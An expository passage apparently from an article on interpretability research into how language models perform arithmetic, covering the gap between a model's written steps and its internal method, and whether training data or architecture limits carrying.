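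A model's written steps don't prove that the network uses an algorithm either. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 after it had added 36 and 59 by a different method. When a model uses a calculator or runs a program, the exact procedure happens outside the network, and the model only has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers. Models that write out their reasoning and use tools can solve problems far harder than 226 − 68, but this doesn't show how they would answer 226 − 68 without written reasoning or tools.

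### Training or architecture

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, and that later corrections, such as steering a model's activations, may not be enough. They suspect that models learn simple strategies early and then reinforce them. They propose regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, as a possible remedy, but say it is unclear whether it would work.

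Some evidence suggests that the training data matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication, including products of two four-digit numbers. The researchers put a space before each digit of the answer. The space has no digit to represent, and the model uses its position to represent the carry into the next digit. The researchers argue that this doesn't contradict the work on heuristics, because the training data of large language models never forced them to carry systematically.

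The case for a new architecture is weaker. This model is a transformer, and so are many of the networks that learned a general method for modular addition, so transformers can learn carries and general procedures, at least when they train on little else. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, and one that already gets 97 per cent of short additions right may gain very little from improving on the rest.

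To test whether training or architecture matters more, one could train two otherwise identical language models on the same sums, adding spaces or written carries for only one of them. If that model handled longer numbers better and its neurons passed carries between columns, training would be the main obstacle. If it did no better, the case for changing the architecture would be stronger.
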